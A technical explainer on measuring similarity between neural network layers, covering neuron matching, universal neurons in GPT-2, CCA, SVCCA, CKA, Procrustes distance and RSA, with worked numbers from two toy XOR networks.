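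For networks A and B, however, the score is 0 with ε = 0.5, even though both hidden layers span XOR, the one function that both outputs need. The part that the other layer can't reproduce is 82% of the length of h1, 100% of h2, and 71% of g1 and g2, so the algorithm removes all four neurons. The score doesn't reflect the shared function because it tests whether each individual neuron lies in the other layer's subspace, and each layer produces XOR only as a combination of neurons.

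Johnson also argues that two subspaces without a match may still be isomorphic, which would make them structurally the same. This argument is weaker, because any two subspaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic. A neuron that detects cats and a neuron that detects cars each span a line, so their subspaces are isomorphic, but that doesn't make the neurons similar.

### Choosing a baseline

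When a neuron is compared with thousands of candidates, one of them can match it fairly well by chance. A matching score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what score unrelated neurons would get. Two groups of researchers used different baselines and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) calculated one-to-one scores for pairs of trained ResNet-20 image classifiers and pairs of untrained ones, which had random weights. Some versions were up to 32 times as wide as the original, but the score hardly changed with width. At all but the smallest widths, untrained pairs scored higher than trained pairs. The researchers concluded from this that the trained networks do not converge on a single set of axes.

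Khosla and Williams instead gradually rotated one network's layer from its original axes to random ones, and calculated its soft-matching score with the other network at each step. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotation should make no difference on average. But the score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. Rotation also lowered the score when the two networks had different architectures (ResNet-20 and VGG-16) or different training images.

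The hidden layers of Networks A and B give the opposite result. Replacing h1 and h2 with (h1 + h2)/√2 and (h1 − h2)/√2 raises the one-to-one score with Network B from −0.17 to 0.10. The score rises because the second new neuron computes a multiple of OR, which has a correlation of 1/3 with both g1 and g2. The method therefore doesn't guarantee a lower score after rotation, and the drop that Khosla and Williams found is a finding about the networks they tested.

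The two findings are compatible. Random weights may produce many neurons that respond to a few simple properties of an image, such as its brightness, which would make them easy to match. Training could make neurons more specialised, and so harder to match, while still favouring certain axes over a random rotation of them.

Brown and colleagues also found that the axes matter within a network. They rotated the layers of a classifier with 92% accuracy one after another, froze each rotated layer, and retrained the layers after it. The later layers couldn't undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error considerably, more so for deeper layers.

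Another experiment suggests that much of the variation between networks begins in the early layers. When Brown and colleagues froze the first two blocks of an existing network and trained a second network on top of them, the neurons in the second network's later layers matched those of the original much better.

### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee and colleagues built the rotated baseline into their definition of a universal neuron. They used five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, then subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated copy of that other model's layers. The average of this difference over the other four models is the neuron's excess correlation. For example, if a neuron's highest correlations average 0.8 and the rotated ones average 0.2,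 its excess correlation is 0.6.

They counted a neuron as universal if this number was above 0.5, though they noted that the threshold is arbitrary. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who required a correlation above 0.5 with one other network and didn't subtract a baseline.

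Universal neurons also typically have unusually large weights and a strongly negative bias, so they are off most of the time but occasionally activate strongly. One would expect this of a neuron that detects something specific, and most of them do have a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. The pre-activations of the other neurons are usually roughly Gaussian, as the sum of many unrelated signals would be.

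*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* followed such neurons through training in five GPT2-small models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters, and over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The share depended more on the threshold than on the checkpoint. At three quarters of the way, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

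The paper also reports that setting all universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, whereas doing the same to all other neurons, about 94% of those in the feedforward layers, had little effect. This result is surprising enough to need replication. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of universality, because universal neurons tend to have large weights. Removing them would probably do more damage than removing typical neurons even if they were unique to one model. The effect of removing universal neurons was also much larger in the first layer than in the others.

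Image models also show evidence of shared neurons. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes "Rosetta neurons" that recur across architectures, training methods and tasks.

### Matching all layers at once

The methods so far either compare one layer with one other layer or ignore layers. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match both neurons and layers. They first apply soft matching to every pair of layers, which gives each pair a mismatch score. They then use these scores in a second transport problem, which divides each layer of one network among the layers of the other. This prevents one wide layer from becoming the best match for every layer in the other network, and it allows a layer in a shallow network to correspond to several in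 a deeper one.

To score the result, they reconstruct each neuron as a weighted average of its partners and correlate the reconstruction with the neuron's real values on held-out data. For the language models Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, the score was 0.558, compared with 0.505 when each layer was matched to its best partner. The matching also paired early layers with early layers and late layers with late ones, although the method doesn't require this.

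However, pairing the layers at random and keeping the best neuron matches for each pair gave 0.510. In all six comparisons of language models, the full method beat random pairing by less than 0.05, so finding the right layer added little to the score. It made more difference in brain scans of people looking at photographs, where the method treats brain regions as layers. For one pair of people, the full method scored 0.244 and random pairing of regions scored 0.135.

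Shah and Khosla also tested a version that can rotate a layer before matching its neurons. For two vision transformers, DINOv2 Small and ViT-MAE Base, rotation raised the score from 0.289 to 0.600, and all ten pairs of models improved. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the improvement, because they measured the scores on images they had not used to fit the rotation. They attribute it to the lack of privileged axes in the residual stream. But a method that can also rotate the layer will often find a better match even if the original axes are special. To show that the axes are arbitrary, they would have to compare the original axes with randomly rotated ones, as Khosla and Williams did, and find that the original axes match no better.

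### Does tuning matter, or only geometry?

These experiments bear on a dispute in neuroscience and machine learning over whether the tuning of individual neurons matters. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that neuroscientists increasingly use methods that ignore this tuning, and ask whether it is arbitrary. Khosla and Williams call the two positions "tuning matters" and "geometry is all you need".

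The case for geometry is that the next layer can use any direction as easily as a single neuron. If two networks arrange their inputs the same way, it may not matter which neurons carry the information. The low matching scores that Wang and colleagues found and the small share of universal neurons in GPT-2 fit this view, since they suggest that networks can perform equally well with mostly different neurons.

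The main counterargument is that activation functions act on each neuron separately, which is why retraining could not undo the rotations in Brown and colleagues' experiment. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes that certain axes help a network perform its task under constraints like this. In brains, neurons that respond to faces or food might reflect how important these things are to people, but biological importance can't explain why artificial networks also develop neurons for particular categories. To test the proposal, the researchers trained image classifiers while pushing their axes towards or away from those of a reference network.

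Comparisons of many models give some support to both sides. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several similarity scores separate 35 vision models into families with the same architecture and training method. Separation was measured as the difference between average similarity within families and between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. It was 3.95 for RSA and 3.91 for CKA, which are both based on geometry, 3.59 for soft matching, and 2.09 for a score that allows any linear mapping between layers.

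Layers whose neurons match also have similar geometry, so soft matching's good result doesn't show that tuning adds information beyond geometry. Combining all the scores raised the separation to 12.42, which is better evidence because it suggests that the scores contain different information. Some of this gain may come from the combination method, which strengthens links between models that are already close neighbours.

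The dispute mixes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a network depends on its particular axes, which the rotation experiments support for layers with activation functions. The second is that different networks learn the same axes. Image classifiers do so more than chance would predict, but in the GPT-2 models only a few per cent of neurons had, or nearly had, a close counterpart in every other model. A description of a neuron in one language model is therefore unlikely to apply to any single neuron in another, unless the neuron is one of those few.

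## Scoring the similarity of two layers

Most comparisons of whole layers reduce two representation matrices, X and Y, to one number without pairing neurons. The rows of X and Y come from the same inputs in the same order. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) distinguishes scores that fit a mapping to line up one layer's neurons with the other's from scores that compare how the two layers arrange the inputs.

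Nearly all of them begin by centring each neuron's activation vector. On the four binary inputs, the entries of a centred vector add up to zero, so these vectors fill only three dimensions. Convenient axes are the centred versions of XOR, the sum x1 + x2 and the difference x1 − x2, each rescaled to length 1:

- XOR: (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5)
- Sum: (−0.71, 0, 0, 0.71)
- Difference: (0, −0.71, 0.71, 0)

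The axes are perpendicular to one another, and the hidden neurons of Networks A and B have these coordinates along them:

| Neuron | XOR | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| h2 | −0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| g1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| g2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.71 |

Adding the squares of each layer's coordinates gives its total variation, which is 2.75 for Network A and 1.5 for Network B. XOR contributes 0.25 (9%) to Network A's total and 0.5 (33%) to Network B's. The rest of the variation lies along the sum in Network A and along the difference in Network B.

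### Canonical correlation analysis

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity scores, traces canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to a 1936 paper by Harold Hotelling. It works as follows:

1. Find the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly with each other. Their correlation is ρ1.
2. Repeat the search among sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same layer. This gives ρ2, ρ3 and so on.
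3. Stop when the smaller layer has no dimensions left, and average the correlations.

For the hidden layers of Networks A and B, the best pair of weighted sums is h1 − 2h2 and g1 + g2. Both equal XOR, the output of both networks, so ρ1 = 1. The only remaining axis is the sum axis for Network A and the difference axis for Network B. These axes are perpendicular, so ρ2 = 0 and the mean of ρ1 and ρ2 is 0.5.

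In practice, a program computes all the pairs together. It first replaces each layer's neurons with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace, a step called whitening. The canonical correlations are the singular values of the matrix of inner products between the two new sets of vectors. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its main perpendicular directions.) Because whitening keeps only the subspace, no invertible mixing of a layer's neurons changes the score.

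A similar method, linear regression, predicts each neuron in one layer from a weighted sum of the other layer's neurons. The score is the share of variation that the predictions explain, and it depends on which layer is the predictor. Network B's neurons can reproduce only the XOR part of Network A's, so they explain 9% of the variation in Network A's neurons. Network A's neurons explain 33% of the variation in Network B's.

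### SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues saw a weakness in plain CCA. Suppose a layer with 50 dimensions matches 50 of the 200 dimensions in each of two larger layers. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one of the larger layers and carry useful information in the other. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 in both cases.

Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), therefore discards minor directions first. It finds each layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its values vary most, and keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variation. It then applies CCA to what remains and averages the correlations. Uniform rescaling and rotation do not affect the score, but other ways of mixing a layer's neurons can, because they may change which directions the first step keeps.

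The threshold can change the SVCCA score a lot. The main component of Network A's hidden layer explains 93% of the layer's variation, so a threshold of 99% keeps both components and SVCCA gives 0.5, the same as CCA. A threshold of 90% would keep only the main component, which lies close to the sum axis, and the score would fall to 0.15.

A 2018 variant, projection-weighted CCA, keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of a layer's activations. The score depends on which layer supplies the weights, and is 0.19 with weights from Network A and 0.41 with weights from Network B.

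### Centred kernel alignment

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no search for matching directions. Its formula is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are centred and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared inner products between all neurons of one layer and all neurons of the other. For Networks A and B, the four inner products are 0, 0, −0.25 and −0.25, so the numerator is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

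The denominator does the same within each layer. The inner products among h1 and h2 are 2, 1, 1 and 0.75, which gives √6.5625 = 2.562. Those among g1 and g2 are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75, which gives √1.25 = 1.118. The score is

0.125 / (2.562 × 1.118) = 0.04

CKA is also the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, by the identity that links neurons and inputs. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when a layer is rotated or uniformly rescaled. Kornblith and colleagues point out that statisticians had known the linear version for decades under other names, such as the RV coefficient.

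The word "kernel" refers to a more general version, which replaces the inner product of two rows with another measure of their similarity. A common choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), where a small σ emphasizes inputs that are close together. Kornblith and colleagues found that this kernel and the linear one gave similar results in most of their experiments.

### Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one layer to fit the other as well as possible:

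d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q

If the layers have different numbers of neurons, researchers can add columns of zeros to the smaller one. The best Q has an exact solution, and the squared distance is

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s1 + s2 + …)

where s1, s2, … are the singular values of XᵀY. For Networks A and B, the only one that isn't zero is 0.354. The best rotation lines up h2 with −(g1 + g2)/√2, which is a multiple of XOR with the sign reversed. It also lines up h1 with (g1 − g2)/√2, but these two are perpendicular, so that pair contributes nothing. The squared distance is 2.75 + 1.5 − 0.71 = 3.54, and the distance is 1.88.

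This number would grow if a layer's activations were larger. An angle θ avoids the problem:

cos θ = (s1 + s2 + …) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Here cos θ = 0.354/(1.658 × 1.225) = 0.17, so the angle is about 80 degrees, where 0 is a perfect fit and 90 the worst possible fit. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) uses both the cosine, as a similarity, and the angle, as a distance. One can also scale both matrices to length 1 before fitting. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2, the range that *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) gives for normalised matrices. For Networks A and B, this squared distance is 1.65.

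### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) for cases where nobody knows which neurons correspond, such as comparisons between people and monkeys. A researcher chooses a measure of dissimilarity, calculates it for every pair of inputs in each layer, and correlates the two lists of results. The correlation is usually Spearman's, which uses ranks instead of values. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two layers therefore count as similar when they rank the pairs of inputs in the same order.

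With squared Euclidean distance as the dissimilarity, the hidden layers give these lists:

| Pair of inputs | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 01 and 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 2 | 1 |

The rank correlation is −0.87. Inputs 00 and 11 are the furthest apart in Network A but coincide in Network B, and the reverse is true of 01 and 10.

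With Euclidean distances, RSA is unaffected by rotation, uniform rescaling and constants added to the neurons. Many studies instead measure distance as one minus the correlation between two rows. This measure subtracts each row's mean across neurons, which removes the row's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so most rotations change it. It also can't be used here, because the row for 00 is all zeros and its correlation with any other row is undefined.

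### Why the scores disagree

The table collects the results for the two hidden layers, together with the changes to a layer that leave each score as it was:

| Score | A and B | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 | Same | Same | Same |
| SVCCA (99%) | 0.5 | Same | Same | Same only if it keeps the same subspace |
| Linear regression | 0.09 or 0.33 | Same | Same | Same only for the predictor |
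| Linear CKA | 0.04 | Same | Same | Can change |
| Procrustes distance | 1.88 | Same | Changes | Can change |
| Procrustes angle | 80° | Same | Same | Can change |
| RSA (Euclidean) | −0.87 | Same | Same | Can change |

The main disagreement is between CCA and CKA. Kornblith and colleagues explain it by writing both in terms of principal components. Let ui be the components of X, each scaled to length 1, and λi the variation that each one explains. Let vj and μj be the same for Y. The mean of the squared canonical correlations is

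Σi Σj (ui · vj)² / p

where p is the number of neurons in the smaller layer, and linear CKA is

Σi Σj λi μj (ui · vj)² / (√Σi λi² √Σj μj²)

Both formulas sum the agreement between each component of one layer and each component of the other. CCA counts every agreement equally, whereas CKA multiplies each one by the variation that the two components explain. XOR is the only direction that the hidden layers share, and it accounts for little of their variation. CKA's entire numerator is therefore XOR's contribution, 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. In CCA, whitening stretches XOR to length 1 in both layers, so the agreement counts in full.

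Neither treatment is right for every purpose. The output neurons of both networks need only XOR, so a score close to zero hides the most important thing the layers have in common. But noise can dominate a score that gives tiny variations full weight. Rescaling a neuron can also change CKA without changing the network's outputs. If h2 were ten times as large and its outgoing weight a tenth as large, Network A would give the same outputs and CCA would still be 0.5, but CKA would rise from 0.04 to 0.15.

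Noise can also lower CKA, even when one layer contains everything in the other. Qian and Pehlevan consider a layer whose values vary along k directions, and a second layer that contains the same values plus strong, unrelated noise spread over many neurons. With P data points, CKA between the two is at most about √(k/P), which is 0.1 for 10 directions and 1,000 data points.

### When neurons outnumber inputs

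The canonical correlation of 1 between Networks A and B is weak evidence that their hidden layers are similar. Any two layers with two neurons each would have ρ1 = 1 on these inputs, provided that neither layer's centred vectors lie on a single line. Each such layer spans a plane in the three-dimensional space of centred vectors, and two planes through the origin of that space always share a line. The lowest mean canonical correlation two such layers could have is therefore 0.5, and two randomly chosen planes would average 0.75. The line that Networks A and B share is XOR, which is informative, but the score doesn't show it.

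When each layer has three neurons whose centred vectors don't lie in one plane, those vectors span all three dimensions. Any two such layers therefore have canonical correlations of 1, 1 and 1, whatever their neurons compute, so the correlations can't distinguish them.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that this problem affects every score that is unchanged by invertible mixing, not just CCA. In the simplest case, two layers each have as many neurons as there are inputs and no linear dependencies, so their matrices X and Y are square and invertible. Then Y = XA, where A = X⁻¹Y is also invertible. A score that is unchanged by invertible mixing must therefore give any two such layers the same similarity to any third layer Z.

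The effect sets in gradually. Centring the activations over n inputs leaves n − 1 dimensions, and a layer that spans a random p-dimensional subspace of these captures on average p/(n − 1) of the squared length of any given vector. Two unrelated layers with 500 neurons each would therefore have an average squared canonical correlation of about 0.05 on 10,000 inputs, but 0.5 on 1,000. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that, for the widest convolutional layers, a score of this kind would need more examples than the network was trained on.

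CKA remains usable when neurons outnumber inputs, because not every layer can be rotated into every other. But small samples inflate it, so *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* uses a corrected version, which can be negative.

### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a check for comparing similarity scores. If two networks have the same architecture but start training from different random weights, the fourth layer of one, for example, should be most similar to the fourth layer of the other. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often each score was highest for the matching layer, excluding the output layer.

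| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA's numerator without the denominator | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, narrow kernel | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, wide kernel | 99.3% |

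Guessing would be right about one time in ten, so most versions of CCA did little better than chance and one did worse. SVCCA did poorly whatever the threshold. CKA's numerator scored low on its own, so the normalisation matters as well as the weighting by variation.

Width may partly explain CCA's failure. Unrelated layers get higher canonical correlations when they have more neurons, so a wide layer could score higher than the correct one. The results for transformers fit this explanation. All their layers had the same width, and every score did clearly better than chance, with the mean squared canonical correlation among the best. The poor results for image classifiers therefore do not show that CCA fails everywhere.

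The check also relies on the assumption that layers in the same position really are the most similar. This seems reasonable for copies of one architecture, and CKA's near-perfect result would be hard to explain otherwise. For different architectures, there is no correct answer to check against. When Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare networks of different depths, the results suggested that the additional layers of a deeper network fit in between those of a shallower one.

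They did confirm another of CKA's results independently. When they repeated a classifier's layers eight times, CKA showed that more than half of the network was very similar to its last layer. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's values, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding little.

### The SVCCA findings

One of the two main conclusions that Raghu and colleagues drew about trained networks using SVCCA in 2017 was that a layer needs far fewer directions than it has neurons. They trained two copies of a classifier on CIFAR-10, used SVCCA to find the directions on which the copies agreed best, and removed everything else from a layer's values. Keeping 25 directions in a layer of 512 neurons gave nearly the original accuracy without retraining. When they instead kept individual neurons, chosen at random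 or for their high activations, they needed many more to reach the same accuracy.

The useful directions were also spread over many neurons. Even the 100 neurons most important to the first 20 directions gave lower accuracy than those directions, so each direction seems to involve at least five neurons on average.

The second conclusion is that layers reach their final form in order, starting from the input, with some exceptions among the layers closest to the output. Raghu and colleagues found this by comparing each layer at many points in training with its final version. This suggested a training method, Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one after another, starting from the input. In their tests on two image classifiers, it saved computation and also seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

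Of these conclusions, at least the result with 25 directions stands even if SVCCA is a poor similarity score, as later criticism suggests, because it rests on the network's accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues' work is consistent with this result. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks shared only about ten dimensions in the last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons. Ten is also the number of classes.

The claim about the order of training depends on the score. The shortage of inputs is less of a problem here, because comparing a convolutional layer with a later version of itself treats every patch as a data point. But a score that fails to match corresponding layers in different networks might also mismeasure how much a layer has changed, so the claim would be stronger if CKA or Procrustes distance gave the same order. Freeze Training offers some indirect support, since stopping the training of early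 layers too soon would probably reduce accuracy.

### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

To sort many networks into groups, a researcher needs distances that are consistent with one another. Williams and colleagues require a distance to have three properties: it is zero exactly when two layers are equivalent, it is symmetric (the same in both directions), and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. Linear regression is not symmetric, and CCA, CKA and RSA in their usual forms violate the triangle inequality.

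Suppose three layers have one neuron each, and the neurons' centred activation vectors lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The middle neuron has a correlation of 0.87 with each of the outer two, which have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If the distance is one minus the correlation, each outer layer is 0.13 from the middle one, but the outer layers are 0.5 apart, which is more than the sum of those two distances. An algorithm that groups each outer layer with the middle one would therefore put two quite different layers together. One minus CKA has the same problem. With one neuron per layer, CKA is the squared correlation, so each outer layer is 0.25 from the middle one and the outer layers are 0.75 apart.

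The angles themselves add up, since 30 + 30 = 60, so the distance satisfies the triangle inequality if we take the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation instead of subtracting it from one. For Networks A and B, this gives an angle of 60 degrees.

Williams and colleagues derive such distances from a general recipe. Choose a group of transformations that preserve lengths, such as all rotations and reflections or all reorderings of the neurons, and define the distance as

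d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YT‖, over all T in the group

Suppose that T1 gives the best fit of Y to X, and T2 the best fit of Z to Y. Applying T2 and then T1 to Z is also a transformation in the group, so the best fit of Z to X is at least as good as that one:

d(X, Z) ≤ ‖X − ZT2T1‖ ≤ ‖X − YT1‖ + ‖YT1 − ZT2T1‖

The first term on the right is d(X, Y). Since T1 preserves lengths, the second term equals ‖Y − ZT2‖, which is d(Y, Z). If T1 could stretch a layer, the second term could be larger than d(Y, Z), and this step would fail. Ignoring all invertible mixing therefore requires whitening both layers first and then allowing only rotations and reflections, which again gives the angle for CCA. Partially whitening the layers gives a range of distances between CCA and Procrustes.

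To see how often distances violate the triangle inequality, Williams and colleagues used one minus the cosine of the Procrustes angle as the distance. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation, and 14 were under a standard version of RSA. Among the first layers of a large collection of image classifiers, 10,128 of 100,000 pairs were. Violations are most likely when many networks are close together, because one minus a cosine is nearly flat at small angles. The violations also affected the results, since the mouse regions formed somewhat different groups under the angle than under one minus its cosine.

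Proper distances made it possible to represent each network as a point in an ordinary space. With about 20 dimensions, 95% of the distances between brain regions were within about 5% of their true values, and 95% of those between classifiers were within about 10%. Standard statistical methods could then predict a classifier's accuracy fairly well from its position, even when the position was based only on the first layer, which had the same design in every network.

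Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, describe a distance version of CKA. They divide each centred Gram matrix by its layer's number of neurons and measure the straight-line distance between the results. Unlike CKA, this distance depends on each layer's overall scale. They prove that the square of their distance has an unbiased estimator, whereas CKA and the squared Procrustes distance cannot be estimated from a sample without bias. The estimator's error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on the inputs' dimension.

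### What one score implies about another

Several of these scores are variations on one calculation. It starts from the singular values of XᵀY, with or without whitening, and adds up either the values or their squares. After normalisation, the results for Networks A and B are:

| | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of singular values | Cosine of the Procrustes angle, 0.17 | Mean canonical correlation, 0.5 |
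| Sum of squares | CKA, 0.04 | Mean squared canonical correlation, 0.5 |

Whitening only one of the layers and adding up the squares gives linear regression.

RSA and CKA are closely related. Subtracting the row and column means from a table of squared Euclidean distances gives the centred Gram matrix multiplied by −2, so a version of RSA that takes the cosine between two such centred tables equals CKA. Standard RSA leaves out the diagonal, subtracts a single overall mean and uses ranks, which is why it can be negative, unlike CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) shows that rescaling or duplicating a neuron changes its weight in both scores in the same way, so the two scores should usually rise and fall together.

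They also prove that a CKA close to 1 guarantees a good Procrustes fit. If CKA equals c, the squared distance between the two centred Gram matrices, each scaled to length 1, is 2(1 − c). When c is near 1, the Gram matrices are nearly the same, and a known inequality for matrix square roots then limits how different the layers themselves can be. After the best uniform rescaling and rotation of the narrower layer X to fit the wider layer Y, the remaining squared error is at most

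√(2r(1 − c)) × ‖YYᵀ‖

where r is the rank of the difference between the Gram matrices after rescaling, which is never more than the two layers' neurons combined.

The guarantee is useful only at very high scores. If both layers spread their variation evenly over the same number of directions, the error is at most 2√(1 − c) of Y's total variation. This bound is 20% for a CKA of 0.99, 63% for 0.9, and 100% for 0.75, where it becomes uninformative. The actual error may be much smaller, and Yamins and Nayebi prove a tighter bound for layers without very weak directions.

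A high CKA also guarantees a good linear regression fit. Regression can use any weighted sums, including those that produce the Procrustes fit, so it predicts Y from X at least as well. In the same example, a CKA of 0.99 means regression explains at least 80% of the variation.

Two layers can have a low CKA even when a linear fit predicts each perfectly from the other. Yamins and Nayebi take two neurons whose centred activation vectors are perpendicular and equally long. One layer contains M copies of the first neuron and one copy of the second, and the other layer contains one copy of the first and M of the second. With suitable outgoing weights, the two networks compute the same function, and each layer is a linear function of the other. But the layers' CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for 10 copies and 0.02 for 100.

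## What a similarity score shows and what it does not

The hidden layers of Networks A and B have a linear CKA of only 0.04 on the four binary inputs. Before concluding that the networks work differently, a researcher has to rule out that the score is low because of which inputs were chosen or how few there are. The researcher also needs a reason to think the score is connected to what the networks do.

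### The choice of inputs

The CKA between the same two networks rises from 0.04 to 0.32 when the input 11 is left out, but only to 0.07 when 01 is left out instead. Without 11, h2 is always 0 and h1 equals XOR, so Network A's hidden layer varies only along a direction that Network B's layer also contains.

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much the similarity scores between 64 trained image models depend on the inputs. They calculated the linear CKA of every pair of models on each of 23 datasets, then checked whether pairs that scored high on one dataset also scored high on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.756, so a ranking of model pairs mostly carries over to new images, but the scores themselves often change. Scores varied most for pairs with a middling average similarity.

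The training objective made the largest difference. Rankings were most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least stable when image classifiers were compared with models trained on captioned images. Rankings on aircraft photographs and medical images disagreed with those on most other datasets, so comparing two models on everyday photographs is a poor guide to how they compare on medical images.

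### What unrelated layers would score

A direct way to see how much a small sample inflates CKA is to shuffle the rows of one layer's matrix, which pairs each input of one network with a random input of the other, and to calculate the score again. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average over all shuffles, a result that statisticians already knew for the RV coefficient:

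average CKA = √(PX × PY) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of inputs, and PX and PY are the effective numbers of directions along which the layers vary. If λ1, λ2, … are the amounts of variation that a layer's principal components explain, then P = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …). P is 1 for a layer that varies along a single line and d for one that varies equally along d directions.

For Network A, PX is 2.75²/6.56 = 1.15, and for Network B, PY is 1.5²/1.25 = 1.8. The average CKA over all shuffles is therefore 1.44/3 = 0.48. The real score of 0.04 is far below this average, and no other pairing of the four inputs gives a lower score. Without the input 11, the real score is 0.32, which is also below the shuffle average of 0.63. The rise from 0.04 to 0.32 is therefore poor evidence that the layers are alike on the three remaining inputs.

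The average is above zero because CKA adds up the squares of inner products between neurons. After shuffling, each inner product is as likely to be positive as negative, but the squares are never negative, so they can't cancel. With more neurons, there are more squares to add. In a sample of 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers that each vary equally along 100 directions would have an average CKA of about 0.10, and with 500 directions it would be 0.49. A wide model can therefore score as more similar to other models just because it has more neurons.

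Debiased CKA is a corrected version whose average over all shuffles is exactly 0. With 1,024 inputs, its standard deviation over shuffles is only about 0.0014. The correction is specific to CKA, however. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a calibration that works for any score:

1. Shuffle the rows many times, for instance 200, and record the score each time.
2. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
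3. If the real score s is above τ, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise, report 0.

With a threshold of 0.20, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.10/0.80 = 0.125, and a score of 1 stays at 1. The result for Networks A and B is 0, and it would be 0 for any other pairing of the four inputs. Shuffling produces at most six distinct arrangements, so even the best one would occur by chance at least a sixth of the time.

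The calibration assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but tokens from the same text are not. A researcher who keeps every token as a row therefore has to choose shuffles that account for which tokens come from the same text.

Searching for the best layer inflates scores further. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, which can be high by chance alone. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* simulated pairs of models whose layers were pure noise, and the best CKA was clearly higher with 128 layers per model than with two. Calibrating each pair of layers separately did not solve the problem. The paper instead applies the same shuffle to all layers, searches for the best pair again, and compares the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffles.

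### How little it takes to change CKA

Network A's output is h1 − 2h2, so moving the hidden values along the direction (2, 1) does not change it. Adding 100 times this direction to the hidden values for the input 01 turns (1, 0) into (201, 100), and the output is still 201 − 200 = 1. But the CKA between the original layer and the altered one is only 0.03, because the moved point accounts for nearly all the variation in the altered layer and was close to the centre in the original.

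Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general version of this. If one of n points moves further and further away in a copy of a layer, the CKA between the copy and the original approaches

(1/(n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average squared length) × √P

where x is the point's original position after centring, the average is over all points, and P is the effective number of directions in the original layer. For a typical point among 10,000, with P = 25, the limit is 0.0005.

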